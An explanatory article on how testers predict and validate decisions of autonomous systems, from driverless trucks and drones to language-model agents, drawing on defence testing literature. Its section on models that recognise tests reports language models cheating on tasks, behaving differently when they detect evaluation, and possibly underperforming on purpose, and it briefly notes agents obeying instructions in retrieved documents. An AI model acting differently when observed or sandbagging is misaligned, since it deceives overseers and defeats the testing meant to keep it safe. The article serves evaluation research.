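# Predicting and confirming the decisions of autonomous systems during testing

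## What does it mean to validate a decision, and why is watching the result not enough?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in conditions its designers did not list one by one. Driverless trucks, uncrewed aircraft and undersea survey craft can work this way, as can language-model agents, in which a language model plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools. Before anyone relies on such a system, testers need to know how good its choices are. To find out, they need to predict what it will decide in a given situation and record enough data to check afterwards what it decided and why. Most of the literature on the subject comes from defence testing and automated driving.

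Testers compare a system with its requirements by running it and measuring what happens. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the sponsor's real need in the most realistic setting available. Validating a single decision means establishing that the system chose soundly, for reasons that would also hold in other situations.

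### Testing with and without an operator

Planning any test takes four steps, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a testing roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Testers list the tasks the system is for and choose something measurable for each, such as whether a truck delivers its load on time. They then work out which conditions are likely to affect that outcome (darkness, mud, a heavy load) and pick test points, which are the combinations of conditions under which they will run the system. They cannot run every combination, so they choose points that let them draw conclusions about the rest. The results mainly show where the system does well and where it does badly, rather than whether it passes overall. Developers use them to find flaws, and the people who will work with the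 system use them to judge when not to use it.

To draw conclusions about untested conditions, testers need some understanding of what drives the result. Aerodynamics gives them this for an aircraft's flight performance, so they can fly near the edges of the range in which the aircraft should stay controllable and infer that it is safe in between. When a person is at the controls, testers also have a working model of the decisions, mostly without noticing. They expect the operator to look at the conditions and adjust the machine to suit. Porter and colleagues point out that common sense is a set of mental models that people assume other people use. A test of an ordinary truck covers the brakes, engine and controls, but not whether the driver can tell a bush from a boulder.

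Without a driver, that ability becomes a function of the machine. The team has to test it across the weather, terrain and traffic the truck may meet, which the Department of Defense puts at billions to trillions of combinations. What testers know about people does not carry over to the truck. Neither does what they know about other machines, because two driverless trucks may reach their decisions in wholly different ways, while two aircraft obey the same aerodynamics.

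### Automated and autonomous

Only some of the machines that run without an operator raise this problem. In *Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation*, a set of conference slides, Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner (2012) distinguished automated from autonomous systems by the kind of decision they make. Automated systems make prescribed decisions in predictable conditions that their designers understand, while autonomous systems make adaptive decisions in unpredictable ways and in unpredictable conditions. A lift is automated, so an engineer can list the combinations of buttons and floors with the right response to each, then check them all. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) give anti-lock brakes as another easy case. The brakes pump when a simple sensor's reading crosses a threshold, and testing them requires no new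 methods.

Which systems count as autonomous is less clear than the slides suggest. Porter and colleagues include anything that makes decisions from information about its environment, within a particular task. By that definition, even a pressure-triggered landmine is autonomous, since no operator tells it what counts as a target. Yet a landmine is easy to predict because people understand what sets it off. A system is hard to test when the testers know little about what drives its decisions, whether or not it is called autonomous.

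Roske and colleagues used "unpredictable" with software in mind that keeps changing its own decision process as conditions change, but the Department of Defense says learning during deployment is not yet widespread. For a system whose software stays fixed during the test, "unpredictable" is better taken to mean that nobody wrote down the expected decision beforehand, though somebody may still be able to work it out.

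American defence testers were describing all this by 2012, when Roske and colleagues presented their slides to the National Defense Industrial Association. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says its developmental test office sponsored its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and others in 2019 and 2022. In the same years, the Institute for Defense Analyses produced the papers by Sparrow and Porter, along with Haugh, Sparrow and Tate's survey, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, which collects the difficulties that industry, universities and government had named. This work did not settle the matter, and the September 2025 guidebook names two overarching challenges in testing autonomous systems: moving to continuous testing over a system's whole life, and testing how the system decides.

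### One decision, stage by stage

Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perception, reasoning and selection. For example, a driverless supply truck on a gravel track might come to a bush growing across part of the way. Perception turns raw sensor input, which consists of voltages and photon counts, into a description such as "vegetation, a metre high, 12 metres ahead". Reasoning infers that the bush would not damage the truck, but that the cameras cannot see what is behind it. Selection chooses among the available actions, such as stopping, steering round the bush or pushing through it.

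The last stage is called "selection" rather than "decision" because the machine has already made decisions about whether a reading indicates an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are. A person simply sees a bush, but a machine's designers have to program each of those steps or train a neural network to do it, and each step can go wrong separately.

Defence writers often describe the same process as the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe military decision-making. The truck observes when its sensors turn signals into data, and orients when its software combines the data with the information it already has about its surroundings and mission. It decides when it selects an action and acts when it applies the brakes, and then the loop repeats with new data. Selection corresponds to "decide". Perception and reasoning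 together cover "observe" and "orient", but writers divide them differently. Roske and colleagues count both observing and orienting as perception, while the Department of Defense places perception under "orient". "Act" comes after the decision and needs its own checks, because a truck with worn brakes may fail to stop in time even if it correctly decides to stop.

The stages are a convenient simplification, and Sparrow and colleagues concede that some kinds of AI have no clear divisions between them. In a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, for example, testers have no obvious intermediate step to inspect.

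All the stages draw on the world model, the system's internal record of its surroundings and itself, which Sparrow and colleagues describe as a database. In the example, it might hold the truck's position, speed and fuel, a map, and a list of nearby objects with a type and distance for each. The software decides from this record, so a tester who wants to understand a decision has to know what the record contained at that moment. The tester learns this from telemetry, which is data about the system's condition and behaviour that it transmits during the run or stores on board for later. The tester then compares the record with ground truth, meaning what was actually there and what happened. The team establishes ground truth with instruments independent of the truck, for example by surveying the bush's position or filming from a mast.

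That comparison works for perception but not for decision-making because, as Roske and colleagues noted, testers have ground truth only for perception. A survey can establish that the object was a bush 12 metres away, but no instrument can measure whether stopping for it was right. The slides list perception as "semi-tough" to test, decision-making as "tough", and execution, the physical carrying out of the action, as "not so much".

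### The same stop, for different reasons

Suppose the truck stops short of the bush. Nobody is hurt, and the team records a safe stop. But the telemetry might show that the truck stopped because perception had labelled the bush a boulder, which the truck cannot drive over. If the bush happened to hide a washed-out stretch of track, stopping saved the truck, but the decision was still bad. The same fault could strand the truck at any other bush on the route.

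The same outward events could follow from different reasoning inside the truck. In this case, the truck correctly identifies the bush, works out that somebody could be standing behind it, and stops, as its orders require when it cannot see the way ahead. Another driver, following too closely, runs into the back of it. The truck's decision was sound even though a collision followed.

Sparrow and colleagues use the term "bad choice" only for cases where the system understands the world completely and correctly but its action still conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities. For example, a truck makes a bad choice if it has orders to push on through light brush, recognises light brush, and stops anyway. Someone watching from the roadside could not distinguish it from the truck that stopped because it saw a boulder.

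Testers need to tell these apart because they want to know what the system will do at the next bush as well as this one. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that might trigger a stop at anything of a certain shade of red. A car with that component could stop correctly at every stop sign on the test track. Porter and colleagues describe a car trained where the ground rises at the edge of the road, at a kerb or a bank. The car may come to rely on the rise to find the edge, which works until it reaches a cliff, where there is no rise, and drives off. Both cases are illustrations rather than recorded accidents, but the problem is general. The real cue and the accidental one appear together on the test track, so no number of good results there can show which one the car relies on.

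Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers cannot validate a complex system's decisions from mission results and "black-box" testing alone, that is, from inputs and outputs without seeing what happens in between. Results can be enough for simpler tasks. It is easy to measure whether an autopilot holds its height and speed, for example, and Porter and colleagues consider existing methods adequate for this. Results are not enough when the test runs cover only a tiny share of the situations the system will meet, because testers must then infer how it will behave in the rest.

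### Predict, observe, explain

Testers start validating the truck's decision before the run, by predicting it. To do this, they need a decision model, which is their own account of what information drives the system's decisions and how. Their model might include the rule that the truck stops for any object it cannot see past. A useful prediction includes the reasons as well as the action, for example that the truck will label the object as vegetation, detect that its view is blocked, and stop. It helps to write the prediction down before the run, because almost any behaviour looks reasonable to someone who looks for a reason after seeing it.

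During the run, testers need to observe how the system reaches its decision as well as what it does. This takes cognitive instrumentation, the built-in recording of what a system perceived, inferred and considered. If the testers predicted a stop and got one, but the record shows that the system applied the boulder label, they would be wrong to count the stop as a confirmation, because the action matches their prediction but the reasons do not.

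Afterwards, the testers explain any difference between the decision they predicted and the one the truck made. The truck may have a fault, such as a dirty lens, or it may have worked as designed and the testers had the wrong model of how it decides. Porter and colleagues urge testers to use surprises to question their own model, instead of just marking a bad spot on the map. The car at the cliff, for example, processes the scene the same way it processed every kerb, so the testers' model of it was wrong from the start.

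### What it should decide and what it will decide

People use "prediction" to mean both what the truck should decide and what it will decide, and the answers come from different sources.

What a system should decide follows from its requirements, its mission and the rules of conduct. Roske and colleagues divide these into mission objectives (what to accomplish) and behavioural objectives (how, and how not, to accomplish it). According to the Department of Defense guidebook, complete requirements would specify the available actions and the circumstances in which each is or is not correct. Such requirements are difficult to write. In the guidebook's example, engineers write that a robot arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp a tool. A human operator would understand what they meant, but the requirements conflict as written. Because decisions have no ground truth, someone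 must judge which are correct, usually people who know the task. The correct decision need not be the one a person would have made. Roske and colleagues warn that holding a machine to human standards of decision-making can limit its effectiveness.

Testers can use the decision model to predict what the truck will decide, then check the prediction against whether the truck stops.

An autonomous system can have good behaviour or predictable behaviour without having both. A truck that stops for every bush, when it should push through the small ones, behaves badly but predictably. Its users can work around that by clearing the track first or sending it by another road. If testers predict that the truck will stop for a small bush and it correctly pushes through, it passes the test, but the team understands it less well than they thought. Porter and colleagues argue that good performance nobody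 could predict damages confidence about untested situations just as much as bad performance does, and that testers should look for unpredictable behaviour rather than merely undesirable behaviour. This seems right as a point about inference, but it does not make a predictable collision acceptable. Testers have to be able to say what the truck will do, and somebody with the authority to release it still has to find that behaviour tolerable.

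## What makes these decisions hard to predict?

Testers can predict what the truck will do at the next bush only if they know what makes its software choose one action over another. They can seldom learn this by reading the program. Sparrow and colleagues note that such software combines so much recursion, feedback and parallel processing that people generally cannot follow it line by line. The testers therefore have to rely on the truck's behaviour and what they know of its design, and several things make this difficult.

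### More situations than anyone can run

If testers describe each situation by 15 factors, such as light, rain, slope and distance to the nearest pedestrian, and allow each factor four levels, there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Testing each one once, at one run a minute, day and night, would take about 2,000 years. Every extra factor multiplies the total by four, so 20 factors give about 1.1 trillion combinations.

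Twenty factors is a realistic number. The Department of Defense guidebook lists ten for weather alone, including humidity and sun angle, as well as terrain, wildlife, bystanders, enemies and friendly units, many of which can also vary in number, distance and timing. Even a coarse description of these conditions can therefore produce the billions to trillions of combinations that the guidebook estimates. Some combinations cannot occur, such as snow on a hot day, but if testers ruled out 99% of the roughly 1.1 trillion, about 11 billion would remain.

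The truck's internal condition may also affect its decisions. It might treat the same bush differently when it is low on fuel, or when its world model still includes a person it passed a minute ago. The state space is the full set of combinations of surroundings, mission and internal condition. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers cannot solve the problem by sampling this space statistically, because they probably do not know how often each combination will occur in service.

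A system can be predictable even when it faces too many situations to test, if a physical theory covers the untested ones, as aerodynamics does for aircraft. According to the guidebook, machine-learning components may have no such theory. Fast computers can simulate trillions of scenarios, but only with simplifying assumptions that make the results less accurate.

Anti-lock brakes are easy to predict because they act on a single threshold. Sparrow and colleagues group smart cruise control and hands-free parking with them, but expect cars to become gradually harder to predict as carmakers add sensors and let software combine their data to steer, accelerate and brake. How simple a task sounds is a poor guide to how predictable the system will be. Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots any enemy who comes too close. The two do much the same job, but testers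 of the robot first have to find out what it classifies as an enemy and how it estimates distance.

### Cues that only work in the test area

An autonomous car can drive off a cliff because it has learned to detect rising ground instead of the end of the road. Either method keeps the car on roads with kerbs and banks, so training on those roads doesn't favour the correct one. At a cliff, the road ends but the ground doesn't rise, so the car keeps going.

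The car followed the same rule at the cliff as it had before. Porter and colleagues therefore reject the term "discontinuity" in this case, which testers often use for a sudden jump from good behaviour to bad. A graph of the car's behaviour against the height of the ground would show no break. A break appears only when testers plot the behaviour against the presence of an edge, which the car was never detecting.

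Because the car relied on the wrong kind of information, testers have to reconsider every good result they recorded beside a kerb. If it had used the right information badly, for instance if it had failed to detect edges in fog, they could have marked fog as a weak region and kept their other results. A speed hump might have exposed the mistake with little effort, because the ground rises there but the road continues.

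Porter and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than a true break when the system is a neural network, because the network probably processed all the situations in the same way. In software with hand-written rules, a rule can apply in one situation and not in the next.

*Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) mentions a real case that looks similar. A man took 99 mobile phones out in a child's cart, and Google Maps reported a traffic jam. Many phones moving slowly along a street usually mean a queue of cars.

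### Scenes that look alike to people

A human driver can decide what to do from a description like "a bush 12 metres ahead, overcast", but an autonomous truck's software receives a grid of pixel values, and an enormous number of different grids fit that description. The values change when a gust turns the leaves or the light shifts slightly. A typical image classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. If "vegetation" scores 0.51 and "boulder" 0.49, a change too small for a person to notice can reverse the order, and a truck that would have pushed through the bush stops in front of it.

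Sparrow and colleagues call such responses highly nonlinear, meaning that the size of a change in the input does not predict the size of the change in behaviour. Testers who record only the distance, the object and the weather will see the truck stop on some runs and drive on during others. The software may still be deterministic, always producing the same label from identical pixels. Its behaviour looks random because the testers' records leave out whatever it responded to.

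Porter and colleagues warn that neural networks can be sensitive to differences in format and resolution between sensors of the same class, so a system may respond differently to footage from another camera than to footage from its own. An enemy can also exploit this sensitivity on purpose. According to the Department of Defense, small, cleverly chosen changes to the input can easily deceive machine-learning components.

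An image classifier's decision can change abruptly when its input crosses a boundary. These changes are hard to predict because nobody has mapped the boundary, which runs through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Anti-lock brakes also switch abruptly, but they do so when a single reading crosses a known value, so testers can tell in advance which readings will trigger the switch.

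### Each choice changes the next input

An autonomous vehicle's decisions affect what it sees next, unlike those of an image classifier that testers show pictures one at a time. If the truck edges left to look behind the bush, its cameras get a new view, and its next decision depends on that view. Porter and colleagues give the example of a drone that cannot make out an object and moves to get a better angle, or points another sensor at it. Footage from an earlier flight does not contain the view the drone would have sought, so testers cannot learn this part of its behaviour by playing recordings to it.

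The number of possible sequences of events multiplies with each step. A truck that chooses once a second between stopping, steering and pushing on has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of choices in 20 seconds, even if nothing else on the track moves. Prediction errors also accumulate. Testers who could predict each choice with 99% accuracy would get a run of 50 choices entirely right only about 60% of the time if their errors were independent. The errors probably would not be independent, because once the truck steers where the testers expected it to stop, the rest of their prediction is based on the wrong position.

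Feedback can also make the outcome easier to predict. A truck that keeps correcting its position will end up near the middle of the track despite small wobbles, so testers who care only about where it ends up can ignore them. Prediction is harder when a small difference sends the truck onto a different path, such as left instead of right of the bush, and later choices carry it further from the original path instead of bringing it back. This is one reason a failure can be hard to reproduce. Song and colleagues found that crashes and near-crashes are particularly difficult to track, record and repeat.

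### Systems that change after the test

A correct prediction can become outdated if the system keeps learning in service. In the Department of Defense's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle's route crosses other brown ground. Test results for such a system therefore describe it only as it was when tested. Learning from ordinary days can also overwrite what the system was taught about important situations it rarely meets. Song and colleagues add that, as the system learns, the same input can lead to different results at different times. Their example is a satellite, which has to deal with hazards for years when nobody can practically intervene.

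Learning in service is still uncommon, but nearly all software receives updates. Testers know when an update happens, so they can repeat their old runs and compare the results, but they cannot assume that it changed only what its developers intended. For example, retraining a neural network to recognise pedestrians better may also change its scores for bushes.

Users can also invalidate a prediction without changing the software, by using the system in a new environment. The guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle designed for fully marked American roads whose owners later need it in the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps to the left, or on unmarked roads.

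### Models that recognise a test

Language models can pick up signs that they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several such signs, including inconsistencies in the responses of simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. It adds that the next generation of models may easily identify an environment as artificial even if it looked realistic to the last one. Testers cannot vary this factor between runs as they can vary the weather, because every run is a test.

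Researchers have good evidence that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. For all six models studied, the classifier scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one in over 70% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When researchers asked a model directly whether it was being tested, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

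Developers have reported since at least 2025 that some models can tell when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was in a test, according to its system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a model (Fortune, 2025). The same month, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder and frame someone for financial crimes, and the model often said that it was being tested. The company says it does not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

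A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To look for an effect on behaviour, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to the start of a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a dishonest shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

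Anthropic's automated audits also found signs that its models sometimes treat a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states looks for these signs in each transcript, and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about how the behaviour changed or by how much. Testers need that information to correct their predictions.

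A model may behave better or worse under test than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

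The models' success seemed to depend most on what they thought was being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers could only roughly match test cases with real ones, so the exact gaps between test and real results are uncertain. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The test could still help rank models, even though it was a poor guide to how often any one of them would ignore a warning.

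However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do, and by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, likewise treats awareness as several capabilities that testers should measure separately. A high recognition rate is therefore not enough reason to throw out a test result. Testers need to know whether recognition changes the behaviour they want to predict, and the two Fable versions suggest that this can change between releases.

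A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers can measure. The company also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test, for example to improve its chances of deployment.

### Eight assumptions that agents strain

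Language-model agents add memory, tools and helpers to the model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how these additions affect established test methods. Command and control is the work of directing military forces, and an agent might help by keeping a shared map of ships up to date or by drafting plans. The question is practical because in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network and promised to test it rigorously. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

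Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, most of them from the US, the UK and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices and examined the assumptions about the system under test behind each one. They identified eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| What testing assumes | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one case can stand for many | The agent devises new actions to reach its goal |
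| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides while running which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | The agent can gain tools and helpers after certification |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Each step builds on the last, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Results hold until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
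| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free-form text that no specification fixes |
| A human supervisor can understand the system and step in | The agent is opaque and changeable, and may act too fast or on too many things at once |

The first assumption fails much as in the example of the two bushes. Testers save effort by grouping similar cases and trying one from each group. Suppose an agent proposes two changes: moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a unit, so testers would put them in the same group, and a good result on the first would seem to make testing the second unnecessary.

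If an agent can choose its own sources, changing the test scenario may also change which databases it consults. Testers then cannot easily tell whether the new conditions or the new information altered its decision. A language model may also take a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction, so a correctly formatted document may still be unsafe for it to read.

Repeating a run helps less than it would with a simpler system. Language models can give different answers even at settings users expect to be deterministic, and in an agent, an early difference affects every later step. Two headquarters could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake. This variation can also hide the effects testers want to measure. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported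 effects were smaller than the differences between runs.

Memory can change an agent's decisions after it has been tested. An agent that maintains a map of ships from one watch to the next saves its own inferences along with the actual observations, without marking which is which. Those inferences then influence what it does later. Because nobody has installed new software, nobody thinks to retest the agent, and the old test results go out of date unnoticed.

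Changing objectives also make it hard to tell whether a system acted for the right reason, as with the truck that stopped for the wrong one. An agent may reorder a commander's priorities because new intelligence has come in or because it has misread what the commander wants, and the new ranking can be identical in both cases.

Driverless vehicles share some of these difficulties, such as meeting situations that are hard to sort into classes. But a truck with fixed software keeps the same sensors and objective, and its version number changes when its behaviour might. Testers rely on these features to know how long a prediction will last, and agents can lose them.

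Richard and colleagues inferred these strains from how agents and test methods work, and did not measure them experimentally. They also saw only public documents, so solutions may already exist in classified programmes. How much each assumption weakens will depend on the agent's design. Clearing the agent's memory after every task and locking its list of tools would restore much of what testers need, but an agent that loses its memory at the end of a watch cannot give the next officer an up-to-date map.

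## How do testers work out beforehand what the system will decide?

A prediction about a truck with fixed software can stay valid until the next update, so it is worth some effort. Porter and colleagues describe how to build the decision model that produces the prediction. The team first obtains a model and screens it for obvious failures. It then verifies that the model explains what the system does, and validates the model in realistic conditions. Finally, somebody accredits the model by formally accepting it for a particular use. The model can be much simpler than the software. A few rules about when the truck stops are enough if they give useful predictions.

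### Which decisions does the system make?

Testers start by breaking the mission into tasks and identifying what the system decides in each. Porter's group gives the example of a mine-clearing robot, which has to pick a path, tell mines from other objects, and disarm the mines. Its operators might let it do the first two alone but leave the decision to disarm to a person, for instance because the robot cannot judge the danger to people nearby. Testers then have to predict which path the robot will pick and which objects it will identify as mines, but not when it will disarm one.

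A system may choose goals, including limits such as not hitting pedestrians. It may judge the situation, which covers perception and reasoning. It may also choose the next action, which is selection. A team testing the supply truck might mark its tasks like this:

| Task | Who chooses the goal? | Who judges the situation? | Who chooses the next action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | A dispatcher names the destination, and the truck picks points along the way | The truck judges which tracks it can use | The truck |
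| Pass an obstacle | The designers, in advance | The truck identifies the object and what it may hide | The truck |
| Unload | The dispatcher | The truck checks that the bay is clear | A worker operates the hoist |

In 2020, Porter and colleagues wrote that most machine-learning systems did not choose their own goals, because their designers had set them. A system that does set itself intermediate goals can be easier to test, since testers can check its goals and its moves separately. OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, may have had no intermediate goals if its training rewarded only winning. Testers would have to test such a program over whole games, roughly as extensively as its developers trained it.

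Next, the team lists what might affect each decision. People who know the task name the facts that should change the choice, such as whether the bush could hide a person, and people who know the system name the conditions that could make the choice difficult, such as low sun or dust on the lens. Many of these may have no effect on what the truck does, and something nobody listed may affect it, so the team still has to find out which factors matter.

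### Reading the model from the design

If programmers wrote the truck's rules by hand, testers can see in the code that the truck stops when an object blocks its view. If the software consists of separate modules, they can also see what information each one passes to the next. They don't need test runs to find out what drives the decision, so this method requires the fewest resources where it works.

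If a system has hundreds of rules, testers may still have to run the software to find out how the rules combine. They also need access to the code, which some vendors refuse. More importantly, few systems consist only of readable rules. Neural networks usually perform better on specific tasks, so developers tend to use them for at least part of the job. Porter and colleagues expected that testers would seldom be able to get a complete model from the design.

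### Inferring the model from behaviour

Testers can learn little from a neural network's design about what it responds to, so they change the inputs and watch the outputs. Suppose they suspect that a vision component recognises stop signs by colour alone. They can take a photograph of a sign and turn the red to blue, then restore the red and blur the letters, then change the shape. If the component's score drops only when the colour changes, they know that it relies on colour, at least for that photograph. A salience map covers the whole image, giving each part a value for its influence on the label. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls such methods model induction. Some of them also link features of an image to activity in the network's intermediate layers, but in 2020 this was very laborious and had mixed success.

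Model induction needs large amounts of realistic input, and developers want the same data for training. Testers may be able to reuse some training data, but Porter and colleagues expected that testers would have to relabel it first. Recordings are enough for a system that only classifies images, but a vehicle that moves to get a better view has to run in a simulator or in the real world.

Testers can also summarise behaviour as a finite-state machine, a list of the states a system can be in and the inputs that move it from one to another. In active learning, a program chooses inputs, observes the responses and builds the machine from them. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) applies this to a simulated human driver. The program varies inputs such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and builds a machine that gives exactly one output, such as braking at a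 certain rate, for each state and input.

Testers can query a simulated driver as often as they like, but not a language-model agent operating a company's live software. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that active learning could take thousands of queries, and instead builds its model from 2 to 10 recorded runs. The model separates the steps that a correct run must include from those that may vary. Testers can use it to check the next run of the same task, but it gives them little basis for predicting what the agent will do in situations the recordings don't contain.

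### Testing modules singly and in chains

Many systems combine neural networks with a structure that testers can understand. In an example from Porter and colleagues, one module of a vision system finds edges in an image, the next joins edges into corners, and others build shapes, group them into an object and recognise it. Testers know what information passes between the modules, even if they do not know how each network transforms it.

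Testers can feed made-up values straight into any module. To test a module that builds shapes, for example, they can give it the corners of a perfect cube and check whether it produces a cube. They can then try corners slightly out of place, or leave one out. This takes far less data than testing the whole system with photographs, because the testers know what kind of input the module takes and can generate values across the full range.

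After testing each module on its own, the team joins the modules into longer chains, working forwards from the first and backwards from the last. Five modules require five single tests, four chains that start at the first module, and three more that end at the last, for a total of 12 set-ups. The forward chains expose later modules to the real mistakes of earlier ones, while the team uses the backward chains to check whether the last stages would work if their input were clean.

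The chains are necessary because modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. If each of the five were right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be right in only about 90% of cases. Later modules may correct an early error or make it worse, so the team has to measure the combined effect. Feedback between modules complicates this. The method doesn't work for a single network with no separate modules.

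### Screening out obvious failures

An accurate decision model can show that the system makes decisions badly. Checking for this early saves money, because showing that a method will fail takes much less evidence than showing that it will work. If the model of a driverless car shows that the car finds the edge of the road from painted lines, testers can predict without a test run that it will have trouble on gravel. The developers can fix this before the team spends time confirming the model.

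Expert judgement is sometimes enough for screening. When it isn't, Porter and colleagues suggest using simple, fast simulations to look for gaps in a set of rules. For neural networks, testers can ask whether the training task was as complex as the real one. Vision systems trained on flat, still images often fail to recognise an object from a new angle, while those trained on moving three-dimensional scenes do better.

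The roadmap also proposes comparing the system with human or animal perception, on the grounds that evolution has tested those methods thoroughly. This is weaker evidence, because a machine may resemble human vision in the cases compared and still respond to something different in others, as the car that followed rising ground did when it came to a cliff.

### Running the real software in a simulator

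Testers can predict what the system will decide in a particular run by simulating the run with the system's own decision software. The simulator generates sensor readings, the software responds with commands, and the simulator moves the virtual truck and generates the next readings. The Department of Defense recommends using the exact software from the real system when practical, so that the real code makes the decisions even though the surroundings are approximate. If the team simulates the approach to the bush 1,000 times, with small changes in light and position, and the truck stops 950 times, the team can use 95% as a first estimate of the chance that it will stop in the live run.

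*A Software Tool for Evaluating Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Homaifar, Karimoddini and colleagues, 2021) combines simulation with an inferred decision model. It uses a team of drones that search for a target on the ground. When one drone spots a possible target, the drones hold an auction. The winner takes a closer look, and a losing drone keeps searching.

The tool logged each simulated drone's position, heading, rate of turn and airspeed, along with the light, the visibility and the target's true location, but it had no direct access to the software's decisions. The researchers used published papers and expert advice to guess the drones' main states, including flying a search pattern, circling to observe and surveying a target. A learning program then produced rules for recognising each state from the flight data and predicting what would trigger a change of state. For example, a drone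 that detects a target marker while flying a search pattern should switch to surveying the target.

A second part of the tool estimated whether a drone would detect the target under given conditions. It used fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "visibility is poor" can be partly true. Its rules came from experts and published work on image processing. A display compared the drone's estimate of the target's position with the actual position in the simulator, and showed testers likely reasons for a missed detection.

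The researchers chose drones whose internal logic they could inspect, so they could check what the tool had inferred. They needed roughly 5,000 to 9,000 training examples to reach the accuracy they wanted for one group of drones. But they also trained the tool on the correct rules for changing state, which the drones' developer had published. The result is therefore encouraging for systems whose general logic is known, but weaker evidence that the tool would work on a commercial product whose logic is secret.

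Detailed simulations take time, so the Department of Defense advises starting with large batches of simple ones and using a few detailed runs to check them. If the two disagree, the simple simulation usually contains a wrong assumption, which the team should correct before repeating the batch. *SimFusion* (2026) pairs simple and detailed simulators to test two driving programs, Autoware and FrenetiX. When the two simulators disagreed on the outcome, the researchers ran the scenario again in the detailed one. The simulators' figures for how close the vehicle came to an obstacle agreed better when it failed in both than when it passed in both. When a vehicle passes the test in the simple simulator, that simulator's figure for how close it came may therefore be unreliable.

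Testers also need to run the software on the computer the vehicle will carry, because a correct decision can arrive too late on a slower machine. They can then put the real vehicle into a partly simulated scene. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's air systems command, reported a test in which a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed autonomous BQM-177A aircraft as they defended patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The BQM-177As physically flew their responses without any risk of colliding with an enemy aircraft.

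### What the simulator has to get right

A simulator has to reproduce whatever the system responds to. Testers may not know what a neural network responds to, and they are using the simulator to find out. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22. Suppose the truck's network recognises bushes partly by the movement of their leaves. In a simulator with motionless leaves, the truck labels every bush a boulder and stops. Testers who do not know that the network relies on leaf movement will predict the same label on the real track, and they have no reason to add wind to the simulator.

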